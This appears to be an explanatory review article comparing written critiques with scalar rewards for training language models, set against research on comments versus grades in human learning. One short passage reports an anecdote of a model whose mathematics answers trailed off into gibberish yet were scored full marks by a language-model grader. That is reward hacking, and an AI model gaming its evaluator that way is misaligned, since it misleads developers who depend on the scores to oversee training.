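# Written Critique and Scalar Reward as Training Signals for Language Models, Compared with Research on Feedback in Human Learning

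## Marks, comments, rewards and the argument that links them

Feedback is any information a learner receives about its attempt at a task. Education researchers have studied for decades whether written comments teach people more than grades do. Since 2022, a growing number of machine-learning researchers have asked a similar question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the later stages of training, developers usually improve these models by scoring each answer with a single number. Some researchers now use written criticism in place of the score or alongside it, and part of the argument for this is based on how people learn.

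*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answers with `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, but the user wanted n left out. Feedback on this answer could be a score of 0 or the comment "Don't include n."

Both responses are feedback under the standard definition in education, which Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) use in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*: "information provided by an agent regarding aspects of one's performance or understanding". The word "agent" is broad. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) lists books, parents and the learner's own experience alongside teachers. On that reading, an error message from a computer counts as feedback, just as a teacher's remark does.

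A *mark* is a grade, a score or a right/wrong verdict that a person gets without explanation. The counterpart for a model is a *scalar reward*, a single number that training uses to make similar attempts more or less likely. An *attempt* is one complete response to one prompt, which technical papers call a rollout. A *critique*, such as "Don't include n", is written feedback on what is wrong or right in an attempt, sometimes with advice on what to do about it. The *critic* is the person, testing program or other model that writes the critique.

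The example makes critiques look slightly more useful than they are, because the request never mentioned leaving n out. The comment therefore corrects the attempt and also adds a requirement that careful thought about the request could not have revealed. When a mathematics problem is fully stated, a critique can only point out the error, and a good enough model might find that error unaided.

### What a reward changes in a model

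A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole attempt is therefore a product:

p(attempt | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

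The model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. Training a model means changing its weights. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses.

Much of training involves no reward. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then to imitate sample conversations, and only afterwards is it trained with rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these later stages, explains that a reward is normally a single number for the complete response, not for any step inside it. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train to predict how an evaluator would score or rank a response.

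Suppose the model makes several attempts at the numbers problem, and `range(1, n + 1)` scores 0 while others score 1. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of its group. It then makes every token of the failed attempt less likely, applying the same multiplier to the faulty `+ 1` as to the correct `def` and `return`. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticized this as "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that a model can take several wrong turns on the way to a right answer, and that the reward then reinforces those wrong turns too.

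This stage no longer relies on scalar rewards alone. According to Lambert, several recent models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, go through a phase in which they learn to match the token probabilities of specialist teacher models. Kimi K3 has nine of these teachers, and the other two models have more than ten each. But training the specialists still involves a great deal of learning from scalar rewards.

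### The argument in five premises

In his complaint, Karpathy said that a person who has solved a problem reviews what went well and what didn't, and that he knew of nothing in the models of the time that did the same. The full argument from people to models has five premises.

1. Specific, actionable comments teach people more than marks do.
2. They do so through the information they carry.
3. A scalar reward withholds that information from a model.
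4. Training can turn a critique into a benefit that lasts without it.
5. Critiques are accurate enough that the benefit exceeds the harm.

Therefore critiques should improve models more than scalar rewards do.

*Specificity* is how closely feedback refers to the details of a particular attempt. *Actionability* is how much it helps the learner do better on the next attempt. "Don't include n" is both specific and actionable, while "be more careful with your loops" is neither.

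The argument from classrooms to language models depends on the claim that comments help pupils through the information they contain. If comments beat marks only because low grades discourage pupils, the classroom finding would still hold but would have no bearing on language models, since weight updates don't depend on morale. Wisniewski and colleagues find that the effect of feedback varies substantially with how much information it conveys, which is at least relevant evidence for the claim.

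The three premises about models are nearly enough to establish the conclusion on their own. If rewards leave out useful information, training can use that information, and critics are mostly right, then critiques should work better than rewards, whatever happens in classrooms. The human evidence adds a reason to expect this result before anyone has run the experiment, and some hints about which comments are worth writing.

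In the numbers example, the reward leaves out what went wrong, since a 0 could result from a syntax error, a misnamed function or a list in reverse order. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe the usual reward as one bit of information per attempt. This information accumulates over many attempts. If one attempt in ten happens to drop the `+ 1` and scores 1, the model can eventually learn from comparing scores what the comment would have taught it, but it will need more attempts. If only one in a million does, the model will in practice never learn this from scores.

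Making the benefit last through training poses an engineering problem. A critique is text, but a model's weights change only in response to a numerical objective, so some procedure has to convert the critique into that objective. People also have trouble using feedback, though for different reasons. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* cites work by Mandouit and Hattie in which students use feedback only when they hear it, understand it, can act on it and judge the gain worth the effort. A model in training cannot decline an update, but the update may still fail to capture the content of the critique.

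A mistaken score of 0 makes one good attempt less likely, whereas a mistaken critique can steer the model toward a particular wrong correction. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language-based feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained with critiques in view may learn to follow them indiscriminately. Unreliable evaluators are a problem for scalar rewards too. Karpathy told Patel about a model that seemed suddenly to have mastered mathematics, but its solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", and the language model assigning the rewards was giving them full marks. The premise therefore requires critiques to do more good, after subtracting the harm from their errors, than numbers from an equally fallible source.

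### How the two fields measure improvement

Education researchers usually report an effect size, d. It is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average with the intervention − average without it) / pooled standard deviation

A difference of 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 40 is a d of 0.25 (Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues, 2012, *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the intervention group then scores above about 60% of the comparison group. With a d of 0.8, that pupil scores above 79% (Coe, 2002).

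Many writers follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lipsey and colleagues think these labels mislead in education. Interventions rarely have effects as large as 0.30 on standardised reading or mathematics scores, so 0.25 is already a large effect on such tests.

Machine-learning papers mostly report the percentage of problems a model solves, rather than d. Classroom studies calculate d by dividing a difference in average scores by the spread of scores among pupils. A laboratory that trains three copies of one model from different random starting points has no comparable spread to divide by, so a d of 0.5 from schools and a gain of five percentage points on a coding test can't be put on one scale.

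The phrase "improve more" also covers three claims. A model might learn faster from the same data, reach a higher final level, or behave better on tasks unlike those in its training. Hübotter and colleagues report the first two separately. Their method trains a model to match the token probabilities it gives when the feedback is in its prompt. On competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as the feedback, the method matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts and reached a final accuracy of 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO.

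A method that learns faster at first can end up with a lower score, so the result of a comparison can depend on when training stops. The same team also ran the method on science questions, using the model's own correct attempts in place of written feedback. On biology, Qwen3-8B reached 50.6% within an hour, compared with 35.1% under GRPO, but within five hours GRPO was ahead, 59.9% to 56.8%. On materials science, GRPO was ahead after one hour and behind after five.

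There is less evidence on new tasks. Song and colleagues used critiques to train a model on story writing, then tested it on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing. Their best method scored 6.71 out of 10 there, against 5.92 for GRPO. The gap was much wider on the story-writing test, at 8.80 against 6.83. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller gap on WritingBench would be consistent with critiques helping less on new tasks. Tayal and colleagues, who surveyed the field, say it remains unclear when verbal feedback makes learning more efficient or improves the resulting policy.

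### Revising an answer and learning from it

If a user adds "Don't include n" to the conversation, a competent model will revise its code to `range(1, n)`. If the user then makes the original request in a new conversation, the `n + 1` is likely to come back, because the model's weights haven't changed. Tayal and colleagues sort the methods in their survey by whether feedback redirects a single episode or changes the weights, which affects everything the model does afterwards. Many impressive demonstrations of models "learning from feedback" belong to the first group.

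Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve the word "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice, and it is a poor guide to learning. For example, spreading practice out usually produces more lasting learning than practising one thing over and over, even though performance within the session usually looks worse.

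*A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* describes three kinds of test used in research on motor skills. A test straight after practice measures performance. A retention test, given hours or days later, measures what the learner has kept. A transfer test changes the situation. For a model, the closest equivalent to a retention test is to remove the critique from the prompt and ask again, while a transfer test poses a different problem. Improvement that survives either test is *retained benefit*, which is what the premise about lasting benefit predicts.

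Song and colleagues ran the first of these tests. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempted a problem, received a critique from a much larger model, and tried again. Ordinary reward training on both tries taught it to revise well. The team then scored only its first tries, made without a critique. On Knights and Knaves, a family of puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, the model got 35.2% right, compared with 37.3% after training on single attempts without critiques. Across nine benchmarks, training with critiques gave the lower first-try score on five.

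On one of the other four, a puzzle called Binary Matrix, it raised first-try accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%. Perhaps a fix the model learns on the second try can also improve the first, since both use the same weights. Practice at revising sometimes improves first tries, but often doesn't. Two training methods that Song and colleagues designed to carry the critique's content back into the first try reached 80.2% and 88.0% on Knights and Knaves, so lasting benefit is at least possible.

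It isn't always desirable for feedback to have a lasting effect. Most people who ask for the numbers from 1 to n probably want n included. If one user comments that n should be left out, a model does well to revise its answer for that user, but it becomes worse at the task if it leaves out n for everyone from then on.

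## Do comments teach people more than marks?

The first premise is that specific, actionable comments teach people more than marks do. Most research on feedback doesn't test this, because it compares people who received feedback with people who received none. Those comparisons do show how often feedback of any kind fails.

### Feedback compared with no feedback

In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse than people who received none.

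Kluger and DeNisi defined a feedback intervention as giving people information about how they performed a task. This definition covers workplace appraisals, teaching evaluations, school grades and comments. The average of 0.41 therefore combines marks with comments and can't show which works better.

Even if feedback always helped a little, some studies would show negative results by chance, because small samples produce noisy averages. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that this sampling error couldn't explain the spread. They also looked at whether bad news was to blame for the negative results. *Feedback Interventions* (1998), their shorter account of the same work, reports no evidence that news of failure and news of success had different effects on average.

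Specificity didn't explain the spread either. The psychologist Edward Thorndike treated feedback as a form of reward and punishment, and his theory implies that more specific feedback works better. Kluger and DeNisi cite data that contradict this, and add that a weaker version, in which moderately specific feedback works best, hasn't had consistent support. These findings count against the first premise, although some of the researchers behind the weaker version studied motor skills, where feedback may be only a measurement of how far a movement missed. Kluger and DeNisi's own explanation is that feedback helps less when it draws attention away from the task and toward the self, as praise tends to do.

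### Feedback with more information in it

Wisniewski and colleagues limited their meta-analysis to education. They searched 32 earlier meta-analyses for the original studies and kept 435 of those studies, with 994 effects and about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. After the team removed 35 extreme values, the average fell to 0.48. The most extreme values came from a review of music as a reward for learning, which reported an effect of 11.98 for a single experiment. The team couldn't work out how the review's author calculated it.

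A teacher can learn little about comments from an average over such different treatments, so the team also sorted feedback by how much information it carries. Their categories draw on a 2007 review by John Hattie and Helen Timperley, which distinguishes feedback on the task, on the process and on self-regulation. Suppose a pupil works out that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Feedback on the task would tell her that the answer is wrong and should be 5/6. Feedback on the process might tell her that she added the denominators and should turn both fractions into sixths first. Feedback on self-regulation would address how she monitors her own work. A teacher might point out that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so she could have caught the mistake by checking that the total was larger than either fraction.

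In the meta-analysis, reward and punishment carry almost no information about the task. Corrective feedback usually gives a right/wrong verdict and the correct answer. To be coded as high-information, feedback had to contain all this and something on self-regulation. The discussion section describes the category more loosely, as feedback on the task, the process and sometimes self-regulation.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average d | Confidence interval |
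|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

The averages rise steeply with the amount of information in the feedback. But they rest on only 319 effects, about a third of those in the analysis, and the team assigned the categories from the studies' abstracts. Also, none of the rows corresponds to a mark. A verdict of only right or wrong contains less information than most corrective feedback because it leaves out the correct answer, and a grade gives a pupil more information about her work than a reward such as music. The difference between 0.99 and 0.24 is therefore not an estimate of how much better comments are than marks.

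Each average also comes from its own set of studies, and the sets may differ in more than the feedback. Some may contain more weak designs or be more affected by publication bias. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while studies that only tested people before and after averaged 0.63, and pupils would often have improved between two tests anyway. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, and the plot of effects against study size was lopsided only for journal articles, as you would expect if weak results tend to go unpublished.

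Study design and publication bias probably can't explain all of the 0.53 difference between high-information and corrective feedback. In the worst case, every high-information effect would come from a before-and-after study in a journal, and every corrective effect from a dissertation with a control group. Simply adding the design and publication differences gives a rough estimate of 0.34 for that case.

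The remaining difference may not be due to the information. The high-information studies could have involved older pupils, longer courses, or final tests that closely resembled the practice. About 74% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The evidence is also old, since half of the effects in the whole meta-analysis date from 1985 or earlier. A fair comparison of comments with marks needs groups that differ only in the feedback they receive.

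### Pupils given comments, grades or both

Ruth Butler, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988). She randomly assigned twelve classes of Israeli pupils, with an average age of nearly twelve, to receive comments, grades or both. She analysed the results of 132 pupils, 44 in each condition. Half had school grades in the top quarter of their class and half in the bottom quarter.

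The pupils worked on two tasks in each of three sessions. In one task they built words from a set of letters, earning one point for a short word and two for a long one. In the other they came up with original ideas, such as uses for an object. Two days after the first session, the experimenters returned the work with feedback and set new tasks. Three hours later they returned the second session's work, again with feedback, and set two final tasks, which they said nobody would evaluate.

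Each comment was one sentence about something the pupil had done adequately and something she could improve. For example, a pupil might read that she had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps think of more long ones. Grades ran from 40 to 99 and showed how the pupil had done relative to her classmates. The table gives average scores before any feedback (session 1) and after two rounds of it (session 3).

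| Feedback | School achievement | Words, session 1 | Words, session 3 | Ideas, session 1 | Ideas, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | High | 18.77 | 24.27 | 19.36 | 24.95 |
| Comments | Low | 10.14 | 13.50 | 10.27 | 14.27 |
| Grades | High | 19.64 | 16.45 | 19.68 | 14.91 |
| Grades | Low | 9.86 | 8.59 | 10.32 | 8.50 |
| Both | High | 19.60 | 11.82 | 18.68 | 14.95 |
| Both | Low | 9.64 | 5.82 | 10.12 | 9.18 |

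Pupils who received only comments scored almost a third higher in the last session than in the first, on both tasks. Pupils who received only grades scored 15% lower on the word task and 22% lower on the ideas task. Scores also fell among pupils who received both grades and comments, by 40% on the word task and 16% on the ideas task.

People often retell this experiment inaccurately. Thomas Guskey (2019), in *Grades Versus Comments*, writes that the effects held only for pupils in the bottom quarter of their class. That roughly fits the word task in the second session, when high achievers who expected another grade scored 24.95 and high achievers with comments scored 25.36. By the third session, high achievers with grades were far behind those with comments. Butler writes that low achievers with comments outscored high achievers in the other groups on the ideas task in both later sessions.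 Her table supports this for the second session but not for the third, when low achievers with comments scored 14.27, slightly below the 14.91 and 14.95 scored by high achievers in the other groups.

Guskey objects more convincingly that Butler's grades ranked pupils against one another. A grade that shows which learning goals a pupil has met might do less harm than one that places her near the bottom of the class. Butler's statistics also overstate the certainty of her results. She assigned whole classes to conditions, four to each, but analysed the results as if the pupils were independent. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and the events of the day, so the evidence is weaker than 132 independent pupils would provide.

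The pupils in the experiment also may not have learned anything. They could already make words from letters, and all of them had heard the criteria for success before they began. Each comment identified a criterion for the pupil to work on, and three hours later she met it more often. That is a change in performance, but not necessarily learning, which Soderstrom and Bjork define as a lasting change.

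Butler's other experiments from the same years have similar designs. Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, gave 261 sixth-graders comments, grades or no feedback, and the students who received comments performed better than the other two groups. In *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (1987), Butler added a group that received standardized praise. These experiments make a fluke less likely, but Butler worked on all of them and they used the same kind of short, interesting task, so they don't show how comments work over a term of ordinary lessons.

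### Evidence from ordinary schoolwork

Guskey describes a much larger experiment that Ellis Page ran in real classrooms in 1958. Seventy-four secondary school teachers graded a test in their usual way and randomly divided the papers into three groups. Some pupils got only the score and grade. Others also got a standard remark for their grade, such as "Let's bring this up" for a D, and the rest got remarks the teacher wrote individually. On the next test, pupils with standard remarks did better than those with only a grade, and pupils with individual remarks did better still.

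Here comments helped even though they came with a grade, which conflicts with Butler's result. Later studies don't settle the question. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025), in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, cite 2009 experimental work by Lipnevich and Smith in which students given only detailed written comments outperformed students given grades, with or without comments. Their own results suggest the opposite. They followed 99 pupils in four history classes in Madrid through four graded tasks over two months. Every pupil received written comments on all four tasks but saw the grade on only two.

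Pupils' performance dipped when they began to see their grades after a period without them, and rose when the grades were removed. Both effects had faded by the second task of each phase. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2026), in *Should You Show the Grade?*, a summary for teachers, conclude that the change in routine disrupted pupils more than the grade did. They also suggest why the earlier findings differed. A grade on a draft may distract a pupil from comments she could use to revise it, whereas the pupils in this study received feedback on finished work and then moved on to new content.

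With 99 pupils, the study could have missed a small lasting effect. It also can't show how much the comments helped, because every pupil received them alongside normal teaching. The summary for teachers attributes the pupils' gains to feedback "that pointed to something specific". The study doesn't support this, because no group received vague comments.

The most relevant meta-analysis for the first premise is *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021), which covers primary and secondary schools. Pupils who received grades achieved more than pupils who received no feedback, but less than pupils who received comments. Marks therefore appear to help on average, contrary to what Butler's falling scores might suggest.

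Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias report that Koenka's team found no significant difference between grades with comments and grades alone, though few studies had compared the combination with comments alone. In her doctoral dissertation, *Grade Expectations* (2015), Koenka notes that written comments led to better performance than grades in some experiments and worse performance in others.

The first premise holds up as a claim about averages. Several randomised experiments favour comments over marks, as does the meta-analysis that pools such comparisons. The size of the advantage is much less certain. This evidence does not justify 0.99, and large early estimates in this field have often fallen in later reviews. Hattie and Timperley's average for all feedback was 0.79, but Wisniewski and colleagues later put it at 0.48. For formative assessment (checking pupils' progress while they can still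 act on the results), early claims ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, but Guskey reports that Neal Kingston and Brooke Nash found 0.25 in their 2011 review. The safest reading seems to be that comments have a modest advantage on average, though many individual comments do nothing or some harm.

There is also less evidence that comments need to be specific and actionable than that comments help in general. Butler's comments were specific and actionable, if only in a simple way. But many of the remarks in Page's experiment were neither, and pupils still did better with them than with a grade alone.

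### How much of the benefit comes from the information

The second premise is that comments work through the information they contain. Butler's experiment provides some direct evidence, because she compared what each comment suggested with what the pupil did next. Among pupils who received only comments, 87% of those advised to find more short words did so, while 27% found more long words. Of those advised to find more long words, more than 90% did so, while 42% found more short words.

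Butler considers whether these pupils were simply following instructions. That would be a problem for her theory of motivation, but it would still support the second premise, because the content of the comment would have changed what the pupils did. She also mentions that pupils tended to receive advice on what they had done least well, where they had the most room to improve. But pupils who received comments with grades had the same room to improve, and their scores fell.

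Among pupils given both a grade and a comment, the advice made little difference. Of those advised to write more long words, 35% did so, but so did 25% of those advised to write more short words. Their comments gave the same information as those in the comments group, so information alone can't explain why one group improved and the other got worse. Perhaps the pupils didn't take in much of it. When the experimenters asked them to recall their feedback on the ideas task, only 45% of those given both a grade and a comment remembered any part of the comment, compared with 95% of the comments group.

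Attention can't be the whole explanation, because pupils who received only grades had no comment to overlook and still got worse. These pupils presumably lost interest or tried less hard, since a grade doesn't make a child forget how to build words from letters. Their decline makes up about a third of the comments group's advantage over them on the word task, and about two fifths on the ideas task. That part of the advantage reflects harm from the grades rather than information in the comments. The split is approximate because this experiment had no group without feedback to show how scores would have changed on their own.

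Page's standard remarks are the clearest case of comments helping pupils without giving them new information. Every pupil with the same grade got the same remark, so it added nothing about the pupil's work beyond the grade. Scores on the next test still rose, most likely because the remarks were encouraging. Individual remarks raised scores further. Information about the work may explain some of that additional gain, but a personal remark can also encourage a pupil more than a stock phrase does.

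The second premise is therefore only partly true of people. Comments help people by informing them, but also by encouraging them and sparing them a discouraging grade, and these last two benefits have no obvious counterpart in a weight update. This is a reason to expect critiques to have a smaller advantage over scalar rewards than comments have over grades. Butler's figures on recall suggest the opposite, because more than half of the pupils who received both a grade and a one-sentence comment remembered nothing of the comment, whereas a developer can make sure that a critique is in the model's prompt every time.

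## What makes a comment specific or actionable, and whether people keep the benefit

Education researchers use the word "specific" for several different things. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2007), a review of more than a hundred publications, defines specificity as the level of information in a feedback message. By this definition, giving a pupil the right answer is more specific than telling her that hers is wrong. But the right answer is the same whatever mistake she made, so it isn't specific in the sense of referring to the details of her attempt. To interpret a finding that "specific feedback" worked, readers need to know what feedback people received.

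### Five properties of a comment

A comment can refer to the attempt, locate the error, explain it, propose a fix and be correct, and it can have some of these properties without the others. The table lists six comments a teacher might make to the pupil who calculated 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5.

| Comment | Refers to the attempt | Locates the error | Explains it | Proposes a fix | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
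| "2/5 isn't right." | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| "You added the denominators." | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "You added the denominators, but halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Find a common denominator before you add." | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6." | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You should have multiplied the denominators, which gives 2/6." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

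The last comment locates the error correctly but gives the wrong remedy, so a pupil who follows it will replace one mistake with another. Judging a comment only as correct or incorrect can hide the fact that its diagnosis is good but its advice is bad.

A comment can also be specific and correct but not actionable, because actionability depends on the learner as well as the comment. Suppose a coach tells a novice diver that her legs were eleven degrees off vertical when she entered the water. The comment identifies the fault in her dive, but she may not know what to do differently in the air, whereas an experienced diver might know at once.

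Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, a method for assessing AI-written comments on pupils' essays, score specificity separately from actionable advice and from accuracy. Their measure of specificity uses two proportions: the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay (a), and the share of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to (b). They combine the two as

specificity = 2ab / (a + b)

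If three of a comment's four sentences refer to the essay, and those three cover five of the essay's twenty sentences, the score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 0.375. A comment that only quoted the whole essay would score close to 1, even though the pupil would learn nothing from it.

Conversely, an instruction can be useful without referring to anything in the work. "Find a common denominator before you add" would help the pupil just as much if the teacher had never seen her answer. Shute describes three studies by Sleeman and colleagues (1989) in which human tutors either addressed pupils' particular errors in algebra or taught the procedure again. Both approaches worked better than no tutoring, but addressing the errors worked no better than re-teaching. Of two earlier studies, Swan (1983) found an advantage for pointing out errors and demonstrating their consequences, while Bunderson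 and Olsen (1983) found none. Perhaps re-teaching works well when following a correct procedure prevents most of the mistakes that pupils make. It would presumably work less well for essays, because no single procedure produces a good one.

A general comment usually leaves the learner more work than a specific one. In *The Effect of Feedback Specificity in a Virtual Training Environment* (Johnson, Priest-Walker and colleagues, 2012), people practised search procedures over several simulated missions. Everyone got a score after each mission, and some also got general or detailed feedback. The group with detailed feedback improved fastest. People with general feedback improved just as quickly if they consulted the supplementary materials two or three times, but otherwise did no better than people who saw only their score. People chose whether to consult the materials, so those who did may have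 been more motivated to begin with.

A teacher can write a full solution before the pupil attempts the problem, so it isn't a comment on her attempt. To learn about her own work from it, she has to compare the two, then find and explain the error herself. This is easy enough with fractions, but if she has written a long proof, or an essay that takes a different approach from the model answer, she may not be able to match the two up. She may also just copy the solution.

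### Which comments people act on

In *The nature of feedback*, Nelson and Schunn (2009) examined these properties separately in a history course at the University of Pittsburgh. Six classmates commented anonymously on each first draft. The researchers split the comments on 24 papers into 1,073 segments and coded whether each criticism included a location, an explanation or a solution. They compared the first and second drafts to see which criticisms the writer had acted on. For about 150 segments, they could also tell from the writer's replies whether she had understood the problem.

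| Feature of the comment | Writer understood the problem (with / without the feature) | Writer acted on the comment (with / without the feature) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | 82% / 68% | 58% / 48% |
| Location | 83% / 59% | 55% / 54% |
| Explanation of the problem | 62% / 79% | 52% / 55% |

Offering a solution was the only one of ten comment features with a statistically significant link to revision, and the link wasn't strong (p = 0.03). If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 26% of the time. Whether writers understood the problem had a larger association with revision. They acted on 69% of the comments when they understood it and 46% when they didn't.

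Surprisingly, writers understood problems less often when the comment explained them. Nelson and Schunn suspect that students write unclear explanations. Alternatively, reviewers may mostly explain problems that are already hard to grasp, in which case the explanations might be helping. The study is correlational, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

Wu and Schunn (2020), in *From feedback to revisions*, looked at the same questions with 185 American high-school students and many more comments. This time, an explanation roughly doubled the odds that a student would act on a comment. A specific solution was still associated with better understanding, but its correlation with revision was about zero. The two studies' findings differ on both explanations and solutions, but in both studies students were more likely to act on comments they understood. In the later study, understanding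 the problem multiplied the odds of revision by 3.8, and agreeing with the proposed solution multiplied them by 4.4.

An older experiment shows that more explanation can make feedback less effective, even when researchers write it. Shute reports that Kulhavy and colleagues (1985) had college students read a 2,400-word passage and answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The simplest feedback marked each answer right or wrong and gave the correct one. The most complex also explained why the student's answer was wrong and pointed to the relevant part of the passage. Students corrected fewer errors with the more complex feedback and learned less for the time they spent studying it.

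These studies offer less evidence about correctness. In the Pittsburgh course, two experts agreed with more than 92% of the comments they rated, which left few wrong ones to study. Peerceptiv, which sells peer-review software, has published a summary of another study, which covered almost 2,000 comments on the work of 107 secondary students. The students were much more likely to act on higher-quality comments, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

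### Performance during practice and lasting learning

A better second draft doesn't show that the student has become a better writer. Nelson and Schunn make this point about their own study and mention earlier research in which feedback without explanations improved performance but not learning. The feedback features with no link to revision may even be the ones that matter for the next essay.

Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, explain why performance during practice can differ from learning. Feedback may improve performance by guiding people through the task, and tiredness may worsen it, without either changing what they could do a week later. A fair test of learning has to take place after these temporary effects have worn off, with every group under the same conditions.

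Trainers often have no chance to run such a test, and they can't rely on learners' impressions either. Schmidt and Bjork cite a study of keyboard training by Baddeley and Longman (1978) in which people learned least from the practice schedules they liked best.

In *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance*, Wu and Schunn (2021) studied whether 185 students at two American high schools wrote a better first draft of their next essay, after controlling for the quality of their previous first draft. The number of peer comments a student had acted on didn't significantly predict her improvement. The total number of revisions she had made, including those nobody had suggested, did predict it. The number of comments she had written on other students' work also predicted improvement, although that result was weaker for grammar and style.

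The numbers don't clearly show that following advice teaches people nothing. For argument and organisation, the standardised coefficients were nearly the same, at 0.15 for comments acted on and 0.18 for all revisions, although only the second was statistically significant. The gap was much larger for grammar and style, at −0.03 and 0.19. Correcting the one comma that a classmate pointed out may teach a student nothing about commas, because it doesn't give them the practice at finding errors that they would get from checking the whole essay.

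Remembering a correct answer helps when the same question comes back, but doesn't necessarily help with a new one. Shute describes an experiment by Phye and Sanders (1994) in which students solved verbal analogies and received either general advice or the correct answer. Those given the correct answer did clearly better on a retention test, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on a transfer task.

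### Specific feedback in a simulated factory

Jodi Goodman, Robert Wood and their colleagues studied more complicated work. Their participants practised in a simulation and later had to manage more independently. In one simulation, the Furniture Factory, the trainee is a manager who assigns workers to jobs and decides how to guide and motivate them. Researchers can make the feedback in such simulations more specific in steps. The least specific feedback reports only results, such as how well the group performed. More specific feedback also marks which decisions were wrong, and the most specific also gives the right ones.

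In the first experiment, reported in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning* (Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx, 2004), more specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the advantage didn't last over time or carry over to a modified task. People who received more specific feedback also explored less while they practised. This makes sense, because someone who already knows the right decision has little reason to try another.

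Goodman and colleagues argue that specific feedback undermines the learning that people need for later independent work. Their main result is milder, since people who had received more specific feedback lost their lead but didn't fall behind. The team suggests that people may have learned in different but equally good ways, some from the feedback and others presumably from exploring. If so, specific feedback improved performance during practice without reducing overall learning, which could still be worthwhile if mistakes in practice are expensive.

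Goodman and Wood (2004), in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, found that more specific feedback helped people learn how to respond to good performance but hindered them in learning how to respond to poor performance. An average over the whole task could have hidden both effects.

Goodman and Wood propose that feedback changes which situations people meet. A trainee with detailed guidance makes fewer bad decisions, so she gets plenty of practice at maintaining good performance and little at recovering from poor performance. They found that these practice opportunities accounted for part of the benefit in responding to good performance. They report this result only for the benefit, though a lack of practice might also explain the harm.

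In a third experiment, Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011), in *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training*, asked 48 trainees to think aloud while they ran the Furniture Factory. Trainees with more specific feedback did less explicit reasoning about the task and met fewer of its challenging parts. Together, these two factors influenced how well they did later. An analysis of how several causes interact is fragile with only 48 people, and thinking aloud may change how people reason. But the result fits the earlier findings on exploration and on learning to deal with poor performance.

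The effect may also depend on what the learner wants. Davis (2005), in *The Interactive Effects of Goal Orientation and Feedback Specificity on Task Performance*, gave 90 management students feedback of low, moderate or high specificity in a similar simulation. The size of the effect depended on their learning orientation, the desire to develop new skills rather than show off existing ones.

### The guidance hypothesis

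In research on motor skills, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter argued in 1984 that feedback guides learners toward the correct response, but that learners can come to depend on it. This *guidance hypothesis* predicts that, compared with less frequent feedback, feedback after every attempt will improve performance during practice but impair it later. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, call this switch a reversal effect.

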